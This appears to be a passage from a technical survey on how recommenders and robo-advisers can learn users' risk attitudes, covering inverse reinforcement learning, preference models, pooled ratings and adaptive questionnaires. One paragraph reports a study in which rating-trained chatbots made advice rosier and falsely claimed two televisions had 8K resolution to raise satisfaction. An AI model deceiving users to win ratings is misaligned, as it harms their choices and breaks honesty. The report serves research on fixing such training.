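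Singh and colleagues then used their model to predict a second minute of driving and compared its errors with those of a risk-neutral model. Their model's errors in predicting the gap between the cars were smaller for all ten participants, by 2.6% to 22.0%, and by about 11% on average. The gain was largest for a driver who stayed about six car-lengths back. For a driver who stayed about three car-lengths back, the two models did about equally well, as one would expect if that driver was close to risk neutral. The risk-neutral model did better at a few moments for the most cautious driver, all when the cars were far apart and a collision was unlikely.

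For the most cautious driver, the algorithm inferred a probability of braking between roughly 50% and 85%, when the true figure was 30%. The experimenters had not told participants the probabilities, so the driver may have feared a collision, overestimated how often the other car braked, or disliked not knowing the odds. The model is designed not to distinguish these explanations. Singh and colleagues present covering both risk and ambiguity in one framework as an advantage, and it is one for a self-driving car that has to predict what the human in the next lane will do. But a recommender that is about to tell its user the true odds has to distinguish the three explanations, and the inferred probability is not enough to do so.

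*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) has the example closest to a travel recommender. It models a passenger who wants a ride across Washington, D.C., at 5 a.m. and decides every few minutes whether to take it at the current price or wait. Waiting carries a small penalty, satisfaction with the ride falls as time passes, and a passenger still waiting at the end must take the ride at whatever the price is then. Ratliff and Mazumdar used two weeks of Uber surge prices to estimate how the price changes. For example, a price at 2.2 times the normal fare had a 55% chance of staying there for the next period and a 9% chance of returning to normal.

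The passenger applies a prospect-theory value function to the difference between what happened and what she had expected. The algorithm takes her record of riding and waiting, the prices, and the chances of each change. It adjusts the value function's parameters step by step to make that record more probable, then outputs the fitted parameters.

Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated the passengers, so they knew the right answers. In the ride-sharing test, the learned passenger's probability of taking a ride differed from the true one by about one percentage point or less on average. In a separate test, they generated 10,000 journeys across a grid from a simulated agent that followed prospect theory, then fitted the wrong formula, an exponential one, to them. The average error was more than three times as large as with the right formula, although the learned agent's most likely path was still correct.

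Inferring risk attitudes would be harder with real people, for two reasons. First, errors in the grid test shrank roughly with the square root of the number of journeys, so halving the error takes about four times as much data, and few travellers will ever supply even a hundred comparable decisions. Second, it is unclear whether a cautious passenger should take the ride or wait, since the price may rise if she waits and the trip may run long if she goes. The paper's text and the caption of its charts contradict each other on whether more risk-averse passengers were more or less likely to take the ride.

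### Separating goals from caution

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume the goal is known and try to learn only the risk attitude, as a utility function over the total reward. They point out that a cautious person's next choice should depend on how she has done so far. In their example, she can take €50 for certain or a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to be more willing to gamble with €1,000 already in hand than with nothing. When they gave 15 members of their laboratory a similar small five-step problem, ten said they would act differently depending on the money they had collected. Algorithms that consider only the current situation cannot represent this behaviour.

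Lazzati and Metelli prove that even when the goal is known, behaviour in one environment can fit many utility functions, and that two of these can lead to completely different recommendations once the odds or the rewards change. For example, suppose a traveller always pays £30 more for a direct flight to avoid a 10% risk of a missed connection. A risk-neutral traveller would do this whether they stood to lose £400 or £1,000 from a missed connection, so the bookings don't show which loss applies. If the direct flight costs £60 more next month, only the traveller who would lose £1,000 should buy it.

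They show that the utility function becomes unique if one can observe the person's best choices in every possible environment. No recommender will ever have that much data, but it can learn more from ten bookings at ten different price gaps than from a hundred at the same gap. With one participant's answers, their algorithm found a well-fitting function fastest when it took very large steps, which they attribute to the large number of functions that fitted. An algorithm that returns one of these functions without reporting how many others fit equally well makes its estimate look more certain than it is.

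### Learning from purchases

Shops have far more records per customer than airlines or brokers do. The shopping recommender by Ge and colleagues, which treats a product's star ratings as a gamble, learns from these purchase records. It turns each possible rating into a gain or loss:

x = price × tanh(rating − reference point)

The reference point is the rating the shopper expects. The function tanh maps each rating's difference from that point into the range from −1 to 1, so no one can gain or lose more than the price. Gains are worth λx^α and losses −(−x)^β, where λ is below 1 to make losses count for more. The total value is the sum of the values of the five ratings, each weighted by a distorted version of its probability.

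Two pairs of headphones each cost $20 and average four stars. Every buyer gave the first pair four stars, while three-quarters of buyers gave the second five stars and a quarter gave it one. This example uses 0.88 for both exponents and 0.44 for λ, in line with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, and leaves the probabilities undistorted. A shopper with a reference point of 3 values the first pair at 4.8 and the second at 1.1, so she buys the first. A shopper with a reference point of 4.5 counts four stars as a loss. She values the pairs at −7.1 and −1.1, so she prefers the second. The two shoppers have the same attitudes to gains and losses and differ only in what they expect.

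Ge and colleagues trained the model by pairing each purchase with two random products the customer had never interacted with, and adjusting the parameters so that the purchase scored higher. To test it, they mixed each customer's latest purchase with 100 other random products and checked how high the model ranked it. Across six datasets, the model beat the best of four established recommenders by 2% to 15%, depending on the dataset, the length of the list and the measure. For electronics, with lists of ten, its ranking score, which is higher when the purchase is nearer the top, was 21.1 out of 100, compared with 19.5 for the best established recommender.

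This is good evidence that the model recommends better, but weak evidence that it learned anyone's risk attitude. Most of its parameters are specific to a customer and a product together, so it can treat the same person as cautious about one pair of headphones and bold about another. On the electronics data, it has about 4.9 million parameters for 556,000 recorded interactions. Those parameters also have to capture the customer's ordinary tastes, since the formula has no separate term for liking a product. Ge and colleagues found that performance fell by two-thirds when they made the value function the same for everybody, and they took this as a sign that judgements of gain and loss are personal. Performance would also fall if the parameters mostly recorded who likes what. Three of the six datasets, including one of a million film ratings, had no prices, so every item in them got the same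 nominal price.

### Choices that were hardly choices

The randomly drawn products raise a problem that affects every method in this section, which is that a shopper may never have seen the products she is assumed to have rejected. If she bought the headphones with uniform four-star reviews and the training process drew the divisive pair as an alternative, the model would learn that she avoids risk, even if she never saw the divisive pair. A shop can reduce the problem by recording which products it displayed and using only those as rejected alternatives, but it still won't know what she saw on other sites.

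A recommender also influences the choices it learns from. Once it classifies a traveller as cautious, it lists flights with long layovers first. She picks from the top of the list, as people tend to, and each booking reinforces the classification. Deliberately varying a few suggestions would break this feedback loop, but would sometimes mean showing her a flight she dislikes.

Defaults are harder to spot, because staying with one looks the same as choosing it. Suppose the 60% portfolio is the default in the client's pension plan, where she has $20,000. If her γ is 5, the best holding for her is 39%, and by the formula above, staying at 60% loses her about $56 a year. If her γ is 2, the best holding is 98% and the loss is about $73. So anyone with a γ between 2 and 5 may reasonably decide that switching isn't worth the paperwork, and many people outside that range never check whether they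 should switch. Her 60% holding would be much stronger evidence of her γ if she had chosen it on a form with no default. A switch away from the default would also be much stronger evidence, because she would have had to want another holding enough to act on it.

Habit has a similar effect on travel choices. A commuter who has driven the same road for ten years may have compared it with the alternatives only once, or never. Her first few trips after moving house or changing jobs are probably more informative about her risk attitudes than the thousand that follow.

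Other choices come from constraints. A client with 100% of her savings in shares might want more if she could borrow, so under the original forecast her holding shows only that her γ is at most about 2. An employee books the cheapest connection because her company's travel policy requires it, and a parent takes the long layover because the child needs a meal. A saver may hold mostly cash because she is about to buy a flat, which reflects her risk capacity, not her attitude to risk. Inverse optimisation can handle a constraint if the developer includes it in the inputs, but the app usually has no record of the travel policy or the flat. A short question at the time of booking ("Was this your own choice?") would catch many of these cases and also let the user know that the app is drawing conclusions from her bookings.

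## Learning from ratings of recommendations

If an app shows a user the options and asks which she prefers, it doesn't have to guess which alternatives she saw. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend this approach for cases where people can recognise what they want but can't describe it. For example, a listener may be unable to say what makes a song good, but she can say which of two songs she prefers. A preference model turns many such answers into a score for every option, including options she has never rated. Whether those scores reflect her attitude to risk depends on what she rated.

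### From comparisons to scores

The standard model gives each option a score and applies the logistic choice rule to the gap between two scores, with the consistency parameter η set to 1. The developer has to infer the scores from the answers. Suppose a traveller compares a steady itinerary with a variable one ten times, mixed in with other questions, and picks the steady one seven times. The probability of that exact run of answers would be 0.0010 if the two scores were equal, 0.0022 if the steady itinerary's score were 0.85 higher, and 0.0007 if it were 2 higher. Maximum likelihood estimation selects the gap that makes the observed answers most probable, which here is 0.85. At that gap, the rule gives a 70% chance that she chooses the steady itinerary.

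If she had picked the steady itinerary all ten times, a larger gap would always fit better, and the estimate would grow without limit. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for large scores. They also write the score as a function of an option's features, such as its price and duration, and fit that function to all the answers at once, so it can score a flight that no one has rated.

### Adding a risk attitude to the score

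Developers usually score an itinerary that takes either 8 or 20 hours by averaging the scores of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This assumes that the user is risk neutral about the score. Developers can relax this assumption by replacing the average with a formula for risk attitudes, such as the one from prospect theory, and estimating its parameters together with the scores. Alternatively, they can train a model to score the itinerary directly from its possible outcomes and their probabilities, without assuming a formula, but this requires many more comparisons.

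*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what goes wrong when the formula doesn't match the user. The researchers simulated a robot moving among pedestrians and ran each possible manoeuvre 50 times per scene to get a distribution of outcomes, such as near misses and collisions. Simulated users then compared manoeuvres according to either expected utility or prospect theory. For users who followed prospect theory, a model that estimated prospect-theory parameters chose substantially better manoeuvres than one that assumed expected utility. For users who followed expected utility, the expected-utility model did better because the extra parameters only added noise.

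An example with flights shows how the wrong formula distorts the scores. Suppose a traveller considers a missed connection as bad as 10 extra hours of travel, but treats a 5% chance of missing it as if it were 12%, which is roughly what the study's weighting function gives for losses. She will accept about 1.2 extra hours of travel to avoid the risk. A model that assumes expected utility, fitted to her choices at 5%, will rate a missed connection as bad as 24 extra hours. It predicts those choices correctly. But at a 50% chance, which she treats as 46%, it predicts that she would accept 12 extra hours to avoid the risk, when she would accept only 4.6.

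### Rating the evening or rating the bet

No formula can infer risk attitudes from ratings that contain no information about odds, and ratings given after the outcome usually contain none. Nate and Kate, for example, would both rate dinner at Restaurant A a 10, dinner at Restaurant B a 4 and an evening without a table a 0, because they differ only in how they feel about the odds. An assistant that maximises the average rating will send them both to A. Likewise, an airline can learn from a five-star rating of an on-time flight that the passenger likes punctuality, but not how much she would pay for a better chance of landing on time.

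Outcome ratings can capture some caution. If a traveller's ratings fall faster and faster as a journey gets longer, maximising the average rating will steer her away from journeys that might be very long. But in expected utility theory, the utilities that justify averaging come from choices between gambles, and enjoyment ratings may not match them.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much different kinds of comparison can reveal, even with unlimited data. If people compare finished outcomes and never make mistakes, the data give only a ranking. Kate's evenings could score either 10, 4 and 0 or 10, 6 and 0. Trying A is worth 5 on average either way, so the first set of scores favours A and the second favours B.

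If people make mistakes exactly as the logistic rule assumes, the frequency of the mistakes also determines the size of the gaps between scores. For example, if Kate ranks dinner at A above dinner at B 88% of the time, and dinner at B above a wasted evening 73% of the time, the scores must be 3, 1 and 0. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes. The frequency of mistakes also reflects only how reliably Kate tells two evenings apart, which may have nothing to do with how she gambles.

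Comparisons between lotteries remove the problem for anyone who follows expected utility theory. They determine the total score of each outcome except for the choice of zero point and unit, which doesn't affect recommendations.

Most systems that learn from ratings were not designed with users' risk attitudes in mind. *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz, 2023) tests a well-known 2017 method in simple grid worlds. The paper concludes that the way the method constructs its questions may leave the data with no information about risk, and that the learning algorithm doesn't account for risk either. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) reports that most preference-based reinforcement learning methods aim to maximize average reward.

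A simulation in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests that it helps to ask people to judge the decision instead of its result. An agent moved around a grid in which some squares gave a high or a low reward with equal probability, so entering them was sometimes wise and sometimes not. The agent learned from 3,000 comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. It learned to act near-optimally in every condition when the simulated judge compared how far each decision fell short of the best one available, but not always when the judge compared the rewards collected in each stretch. Even when judging decisions, the simulated judge was risk neutral about reward, so the agent learned which gambles were worth taking on average but nothing about how cautious anyone was.

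### Whose odds?

Users should therefore rate prospects with the odds shown on the screen. If an assistant only asks a traveller to rate "a 40-minute connection in Frankfurt", she will make her own estimate of the chance of missing it, and perhaps guess whether the assistant could rebook her. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which human raters' beliefs about what an AI agent could do significantly changed which of its actions they preferred, and simple interventions could shift those beliefs.

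Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a way to separate beliefs from goals after the fact. In their example, a person watches a robot that is supposed to reach treasure on a grid. She prefers to see it move away from the treasure because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite edge. Their model splits her score for a clip into the reward for what it shows and her estimate of what will follow, and fits both. Under their assumptions, this recovers the correct reward even though her beliefs are wrong. These include the assumption that she prefers whatever has the higher expected total reward. The method can therefore separate a traveller's pessimism about connections from her dislike of long journeys, but it cannot represent risk aversion beyond what the rewards themselves contain.

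If the adviser being trained also estimates the odds it shows, it can earn higher ratings by making them rosier. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses to customers simulated by another language model. The customers rated the advice before they knew how their choices had turned out. As training went on, their satisfaction rose while the true value of their choices fell, dropping below zero in the shopping test. One chatbot assured a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had that resolution, when neither did.

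Their remedy was to show raters a simulated result before asking for a rating. In an online study, participants made better choices and were more satisfied with chatbots trained this way. Showing results works for catching false claims, but it would bring back the first problem for anyone trying to learn a risk attitude, because raters would again be judging results. A developer can separate the two tasks by taking the odds from a source that training cannot alter, such as an airline's punctuality records. The developer can then use ratings of prospects to learn the user's risk attitude, and use the results to check the forecasts.

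### Pooling cautious and bold users

Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that ratings take effort, and that people find it harder to choose between options that are similar in quality. One user rarely supplies enough ratings to train a model, so developers combine ratings from many users. This is reasonable for tastes most people share, such as disliking delays, but not for risk attitudes.

Suppose an investment firm asks clients to compare five options: cash, a conservative portfolio, a moderate one, an aggressive one, and shares in a single company. Half the clients are cautious and rank them conservative, moderate, cash, aggressive, single company. The other half are bold and rank them aggressive, moderate, single company, conservative, cash. All the clients answer consistently. The table shows how often each option wins when the firm pools the answers.

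| Option | Wins among cautious clients | Wins among bold clients | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Conservative | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Aggressive | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Cash | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Single company | 0% | 50% | 25% |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, given enough data, a standard preference model ranks options by exactly this pooled share of wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The model would recommend the moderate portfolio to everyone, though it is nobody's first choice. It would also rate the conservative and aggressive portfolios as equally good, because under the logistic rule an even split implies that people barely care which they get. If the firm had left out cash and the single company, the other three would have tied, so the recommendation depends on options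 that hardly anyone wants.

Pooled comparisons also don't capture how strongly people feel. Suppose moving to the aggressive portfolio raises utility by 1 unit for 80% of clients and lowers it by 10 units for the other 20%, because they would panic and sell in a crash. The move lowers average utility by 1.2 units, but the aggressive portfolio wins 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns not to mention grants for low-income students because most of its users don't need them. They prove that when the data don't record who gave each answer, no algorithm can in general recover each option's average utility, even from unlimited comparisons.

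They also prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility when unrecorded differences between people spread each option's utility around its average in the same way. Differences in risk attitude violate this condition because caution greatly lowers the value of an aggressive portfolio but barely changes the value of cash.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model estimate a spread of scores for each option as well as an average. Developers can take a wide spread as a sign that something missing from the data is affecting the ratings. The researchers tested this on chatbot ratings in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The options' visible features explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for models trained on only one group's ratings, and 53% for a model trained on both. The researchers also suggest choosing options by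 the low end of the spread, which they call risk aversion. But this spread measures disagreement between raters, so a portfolio that everyone finds equally alarming would have a narrow spread.

The spread shows that clients differ but can't be used to tell them apart. For a recommender, the simpler solution is to record who gave each rating and estimate a separate risk parameter for each user, even if the rest of the model is shared.

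### PreFER: scoring the advice before the result

*PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) describes an interactive adviser that avoids both problems, because each client rates prospects and the software learns only about that client. The adviser recommends an investment, the client scores it before the outcome is known, and the adviser updates its estimate and recommends again. It estimates γ, here the coefficient of constant absolute risk aversion (written as a earlier), so the value of γ depends on the unit of money.

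The adviser begins by telling the client its market outlook. In one of the paper's numerical settings, a share either rises by 15%, with probability 0.7, or falls by 10%, and cash earns nothing. If money is measured in units of $10,000, the best investment for a client with a given γ is about $50,000 divided by γ. The adviser makes a first guess at γ and recommends the matching amount.

To interpret the client's score, Wang and Wong assume that she would consider a range of amounts, described by a probability distribution that peaks at her best amount and falls on either side. A parameter for her indecisiveness sets how flat the distribution is. The adviser's guess at γ implies a distribution of the same form that peaks at a different amount.

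These two distributions make it possible to use rejection sampling, a method that John von Neumann introduced for drawing random numbers from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. A programmer draws a candidate x from an easier distribution and accepts it with probability

target density at x / (c × easier density at x)

where c is the largest value that the ratio of the two densities ever takes, so the probability never exceeds 1. The accepted candidates then follow the target distribution.

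PreFER does this in reverse. The target distribution is the client's, and the easier one is the adviser's. The adviser treats the client's score as the acceptance probability, which leaves the client's γ as the only unknown in the formula, and solves for it. The table gives the scores the formula implies for a client whose γ is 5, when the possible values run from 3 to 7 and the indecisiveness parameter is 0.1.

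| Adviser's guess at γ | Recommended investment | Client's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $16,700 | 57% |
| 4 | $12,500 | 88% |
| 5 | $10,000 | 100% |
| 6 | $8,400 | 58% |
| 7 | $7,200 | 16% |

Wang and Wong prove that the score always falls as the guess moves away from the true value in either direction, so one score leaves at most two possible values of γ. For example, a client with a γ of 5, who finds the $12,500 recommendation too aggressive, and a client with a γ of 3, who finds it too cautious, would both give it a score of about 88%. If the client also says whether the recommendation is too aggressive or too cautious, and her score is exact, a single round identifies her γ.

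The table also shows how hard it is for a client to give an exact score. By her own utility function, this client would be better off with $8,400 in shares than with $12,500, because $8,400 is closer to her ideal. But the formula requires her to score $8,400 much lower than $12,500, and about the same as $16,700, which suits her far worse. The score depends on the adviser's distribution as well as her own, so a client who scored each recommendation only by how much she liked it would lead the adviser to the wrong γ.

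Her rating also depends on how indecisive she is. If her indecisiveness parameter were 0.2 instead of 0.1, she would rate the $12,500 recommendation 94% instead of 88%. An adviser that still assumed 0.1 would conclude that its guess was closer to the truth than it was.

### Noisy scores

Wang and Wong do allow for imperfect scores. They assume that the γ the adviser infers from each score equals the true γ plus a random error, and that the errors are independent, bounded and zero on average. The client accepts a recommendation once its score passes her threshold.

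If the adviser relies only on the latest score, the expected number of rounds is one divided by the chance that a single estimate is close enough. If it averages all the estimates so far, the probability that the client accepts the next recommendation approaches 1 as the rounds continue, and the recommended amount converges on her best one. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. (The paper's pseudocode uses a geometric mean where the text uses an ordinary average. With noisy estimates, a geometric mean would settle slightly below the true γ.)

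This method depends mainly on the assumption that errors average out to zero. A polite client who scores everything ten points too high makes the same error every time, as does one who scores by how much she likes the amount. With clients like these, averaging more rounds would only make the adviser more confident in a wrong answer.

### What the assumptions leave out

Constant absolute risk aversion describes the client's risk attitude with one number. It implies that she wants the same dollar amount in shares whether she has $20,000 or $2 million, and it cannot represent loss aversion or distorted probabilities. Wang and Wong extend the construction of recommendations to constant relative risk aversion in an appendix, but do not show there that scores would identify that parameter. They warn that the one-to-one link between score and parameter may fail with richer models of preference.

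The adviser and the client must also share a market outlook. Suppose the client's γ is 5, but she thinks the chance of a rise is 65%, while the adviser assumes 70%. Her ideal investment is then about $8,200, which the adviser would attribute to a γ of 6.1. The adviser would mistake her slightly gloomier forecast for greater caution, an error that also affects estimates from past portfolios.

When the client does share the outlook, the adviser can reuse her γ in the next period and recalculate the recommendation without asking her again. For example, if the chance of a rise increases to 75%, the recommendation for a γ of 5 goes from $10,000 to $12,000.

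Wang and Wong tested PreFER only in simulations. In one, random shocks such as illness made the client's feedback less accurate in about 40% of rounds. For the two simulated clients shown in the paper, the scores after nine rounds were 95% and 99.7% with averaging. With only the latest score, they were 90.5% and 67%, after dropping as low as 43%. These runs show that averaging works when clients behave as the model assumes, but not whether real clients behave that way.

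Wang and Wong compare their method with other ways for a robo-adviser to learn risk aversion:

| What the client supplies | Possible values of γ | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Her own statement of her γ | continuous | nothing |
| Her past portfolios | continuous | nothing |
| Choices among ready-made portfolios (Alsabah and colleagues) | a finite list | an estimate within a set margin of the truth |
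| Hypothetical portfolio choices (Cheng and colleagues) | a finite list | the adviser's probabilities over the list converge |
| Scores for recommendations (Wang and Wong) | continuous | a recommendation that scores above the client's threshold |

The guarantees rest on different assumptions, so the table does not rank the methods by accuracy. Wang and Wong concede that a client who could compare the whole range of investments without error would reveal her γ by picking one. They argue for scoring on the grounds that real menus are short, comparing several portfolios at once is hard, and one mistaken choice can mislead the adviser. Clients may find it easier to judge one investment at a time. But with a menu, a client only has to pick the portfolio she likes best, while with PreFER she has to give a score that matches the formula's definition. To find out which method is more accurate, a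 trial could give the same clients both tasks and check which estimate better predicts their later investments.

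## Deciding what to ask next and how often to ask

Most users will answer only a few questions about risk, so a recommender has to choose its questions well. A price list gives everyone the same rows, and most are wasted on any one person because her answers are in doubt only near her switching point. An adaptive questionnaire uses each answer to pick the next question, so it has to keep track of what the answers so far imply about the user's risk attitude.

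### Updating after each answer

Suppose a travel assistant sorts users into three types and gives a new user an equal probability of being each type. It offers her a gamble that cautious users accept 10% of the time, moderate users 50% and bold users 90%. She accepts. Using Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would accept, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The products are 0.033, 0.167 and 0.300, which add up to 0.5, so the new probabilities are 0.07 for cautious, 0.33 for moderate and 0.60 for bold.

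The table continues the example with a second, similar gamble.

| Type | Before any answer | Accepts | Accepts both | Accepts one, refuses the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Moderate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Bold | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.21 |

No answer rules out a type completely, so the assistant can recover from a mistaken answer. The staircase of sure amounts that Hackethal and colleagues used also adapts to each answer, but it cannot recover from a mistake. If a person whose certainty equivalent is €30 mistakenly takes the sure €24 in the first question, every later offer is below €24, and the staircase finally places her certainty equivalent between €21 and €24.

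The assistant learns nothing about a user's risk type from a question that all types answer alike. If every type would accept a gamble 90% of the time, either answer shrinks all three types' probabilities by the same factor, so they are unchanged after rescaling. The assistant can still use such a question to catch a user who isn't paying attention.

Expected information gain measures how useful a question is before it is asked. It is the current uncertainty about the user minus the average uncertainty after her answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. With three equally likely types, the entropy is 1.58 bits. Either answer to the first gamble lowers it to 1.23 bits, so the expected gain is 0.35 bits.

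A different gamble does better. Suppose cautious and moderate users both accept it 10% of the time and bold users accept it 90% of the time. It can't distinguish cautious from moderate users, but its expected information gain is 0.48 bits, because moderate users are no longer equally likely to accept or reject.

The best next question depends on her answer. If she refuses, she is probably cautious or moderate, and a similar gamble would add only 0.12 bits of information, while one that only cautious users tend to refuse would add 0.53. If she accepts, the similar gamble is better, adding 0.34 bits compared with 0.20. The designer of a fixed questionnaire has to choose between the two before seeing her answer. PreFER, the interactive investment adviser, always asks about the investment it currently rates best for the client, not the one expected to add the most information.

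### Adaptive questionnaires with real participants

Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, built a questionnaire of this kind for cumulative prospect theory. It estimates how strongly a person distorts probabilities, how curved their value function is, and how much more losses count than gains. It assumes the logistic choice rule, which allows for errors. After each answer, the software finds the most probable values of the three parameters, then picks the pair of gambles expected to concentrate the probability distribution most tightly around those values. This method is similar to maximising information gain and is quick to compute.

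The participant doesn't have to wait for the next question to be computed. With 16 questions and two possible answers to each, the software needs a question at only 65,535 points, so the researchers computed the question for each point in advance and stored the results in a table.

Toubia and colleagues tested the method by asking online workers how much they would pay for each of eight gambles, then randomly assigning them to either the 16 adaptive questions or three price lists with 35 rows in total. After they removed people who had named impossible prices, 125 participants remained in the adaptive group and 128 in the price-list group. Both tasks took about three minutes, and the adaptive questions predicted the prices significantly better.

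Better questions may not explain all of that improvement. The researchers calculated the price-list parameters directly from each person's three switching points, but estimated the adaptive parameters with a statistical model that pulls unusual people's estimates towards the group average. A few people's switching points implied parameters so extreme that their predicted prices were absurd, and the model would have made those parameters less extreme.

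A second comparison in the same study is cleaner, though it concerns patience instead of risk. Participants chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, and the researchers used the same statistical model for both groups. Answers to 20 adaptive questions predicted participants' answers to eight earlier test questions as well as answers to 75 fixed questions did, and the adaptive questions took significantly less time.

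*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that starts with a model of preferences and a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to the model's parameters before any questions are answered. After each answer, the method updates these probabilities and selects the most informative next question. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a representative survey of 2,000 Americans with real payments, they were also more accurate and more stable over time, and took less time to collect.

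The survey also found a stronger link between risk aversion and cognitive ability than other methods do. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero average correlation that Mechera‑Ostrovsky and colleagues found across 30 studies. But random answers can hide a real link or create a false one, so a measure less affected by them could raise or lower the correlation.

Unlike fixed lists, adaptive questions can give people a reason to misreport their preferences, because early answers determine later offers and one of the choices will be paid out. A person could claim to prefer a gamble to a sure €20 so that the next question offers her a sure €30. Toubia and colleagues suggest choosing the question that will count for payment before the questionnaire begins, and asking it at the end if it hasn't come up. They think the problem is mostly theoretical as long as participants don't know how the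 software picks questions. A recommender's users have more time to work out how it responds to their answers. A traveller who turns down an airline's offer of £100 to take a later flight, and is offered £150 the next time, will soon learn to turn down the first offer.

Some people also treat the questions as arithmetic. In a later study with the same questionnaire, a group of MBA students took much longer than everyone else, and their own reports suggested they were calculating expected values. Their answers may show how they think people ought to choose, and an adviser shouldn't assume they will feel the same way about their own savings.

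### Designing questions to separate candidates

Cheng and colleagues instead treat questioning as inverse reinforcement learning. The learner designs the situations in which it observes a client, rather than watching her in whatever situations she happens to meet. It has a finite list of candidate attitudes, each a spectral risk measure paired with a cost function over outcomes. In each situation, it shows the client options with known odds, she picks the one she considers best, and the learner designs the next situation.

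Suppose the list holds two candidates. One scores an option by the average of its worst 20% of outcomes, the other by the average of its worst 60%. The learner offers a choice between a 40% chance of losing €500 and a 15% chance of losing €1,000.

| Option | Average loss in the worst 20% | Average loss in the worst 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of losing €500 | €500 | €333 |
| 15% chance of losing €1,000 | €750 | €250 |

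The more cautious candidate prefers the smaller loss and the other prefers the rarer one, so the client's choice distinguishes them. The paper's identifiability theorem guarantees a separating question for any two candidates only when there are at least three possible outcomes. With only two outcomes, losing €500 and losing nothing, everyone would pick the option with the smaller chance of loss, however cautious they were.

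The learner updates its confidence by regret, which is how much worse the client's choice is than the best available one in the eyes of a given candidate. If she picks the 40% chance of losing €500, the regret is zero for the first candidate and €83 for the second. Each candidate's weight is proportional to

e^(−k × total regret so far)

where k sets how fast the learner draws conclusions. With losses measured in thousands of euros and k at 4, the value in the paper's main simulations, the first candidate's weight rises from 50% to 58%. If she picks the other option, the regret for the first candidate is €250, and its weight falls to 27%.

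If the client never made mistakes, one answer would have settled the matter, because the second candidate would never choose the €500 option. Cheng and colleagues use the gentler rule partly because it might withstand mistakes, but they don't test that. They suggest a Bayesian version with explicit error probabilities as future work, an approach Toubia and colleagues had already used.

The learner can also use regret to design the next question. For two candidates, it calculates the regret of each from accepting the other's choice, and picks the question for which the product of the two regrets is largest. In the example, with the first option fixed, the best alternative is a 15% chance of losing €1,000. At 10% the more cautious candidate would be indifferent between the two options, and at 20% the other would be, so in either case one possible answer would rule out neither candidate. The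 learner can apply the rule to the two candidates with the highest weights, or average it over all pairs.

The paper proves that even random questions eventually give the true attitude all the weight, but in simulations with 36 candidates this took up to 5,000 rounds. Both design rules reached the answer much faster. A robo-adviser can ask perhaps a dozen questions, and the paper acknowledges that nobody will answer hundreds. Raising k makes the learner settle on a candidate sooner, but increases the risk that it is the wrong one.

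The paper also proves that, if the costs of outcomes are known, one question can distinguish all the candidates on the list. For 36 candidates, that question would need 36 options spread over 73 loss sizes. A real client probably couldn't pick the best of 36 such options, but the paper's simulations all use a client who always chooses correctly.

### When the true attitude is not on the list

One experiment tested what happens when the right answer is missing. The learner had 21 candidates, which averaged the worst 10%, 14%, 18% and so on up to 90% of outcomes. The simulated client averaged the worst 24%, halfway between two candidates. With designed questions, the learner was uncertain at first, then settled on one of those two as if it were correct. With random questions, it never settled on a candidate.

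Settling on the nearest candidate does little harm when the nearest is 22% or 26%, but the danger is greater with a short list. Suppose the candidates are the three types from the start of this section and the user accepts the gamble 70% of the time. After the user accepts 70 of 100 such gambles, Bayes' rule gives the moderate type a probability of more than 99.9%, although that type accepts only half the time. The probabilities only compare the candidates with one another, so they don't show whether all of them fit poorly. The developer can detect this by checking predictions against answers, since a moderate user would almost never accept 70 times out of 100.

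A continuous range of parameters, like the one Toubia and colleagues use, removes the gaps between candidates but still assumes a formula. Questions that are good for estimating a formula's parameters can be useless for testing the formula itself. For example, a questionnaire that assumes square-root utility could keep offering chances of a prize or nothing, where a user who squares probabilities instead would make the same choices. It is worth including one or two questions on which the formulas disagree, even though the questionnaire's own criterion will rate them poorly.

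### Weighing the cost of a question

So far, only the user's patience has limited how many questions a system asks. Alsabah and colleagues assign a dollar cost to each question. Each month, their robo-adviser either asks the client to choose a portfolio herself or invests using its current estimate of her risk aversion. They assume that choosing takes her an hour of research, valued at $29.51, the hourly equivalent of the median US household income. On an average account of $37,500, that is 0.08% of her money each time she is asked.

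The adviser asks the client a fixed number of times in each state of the market (low, medium or high volatility), averages her answers for that state, and from then on invests without asking. Her true parameter lies between 2.2, which means holding only shares, and 8.3, which means holding a fifth in shares, and any one answer can miss it by up to 3. Even so, five questions per state were enough for the simulated adviser to come close, within two years, to the results of an adviser that knew her attitude from the start.

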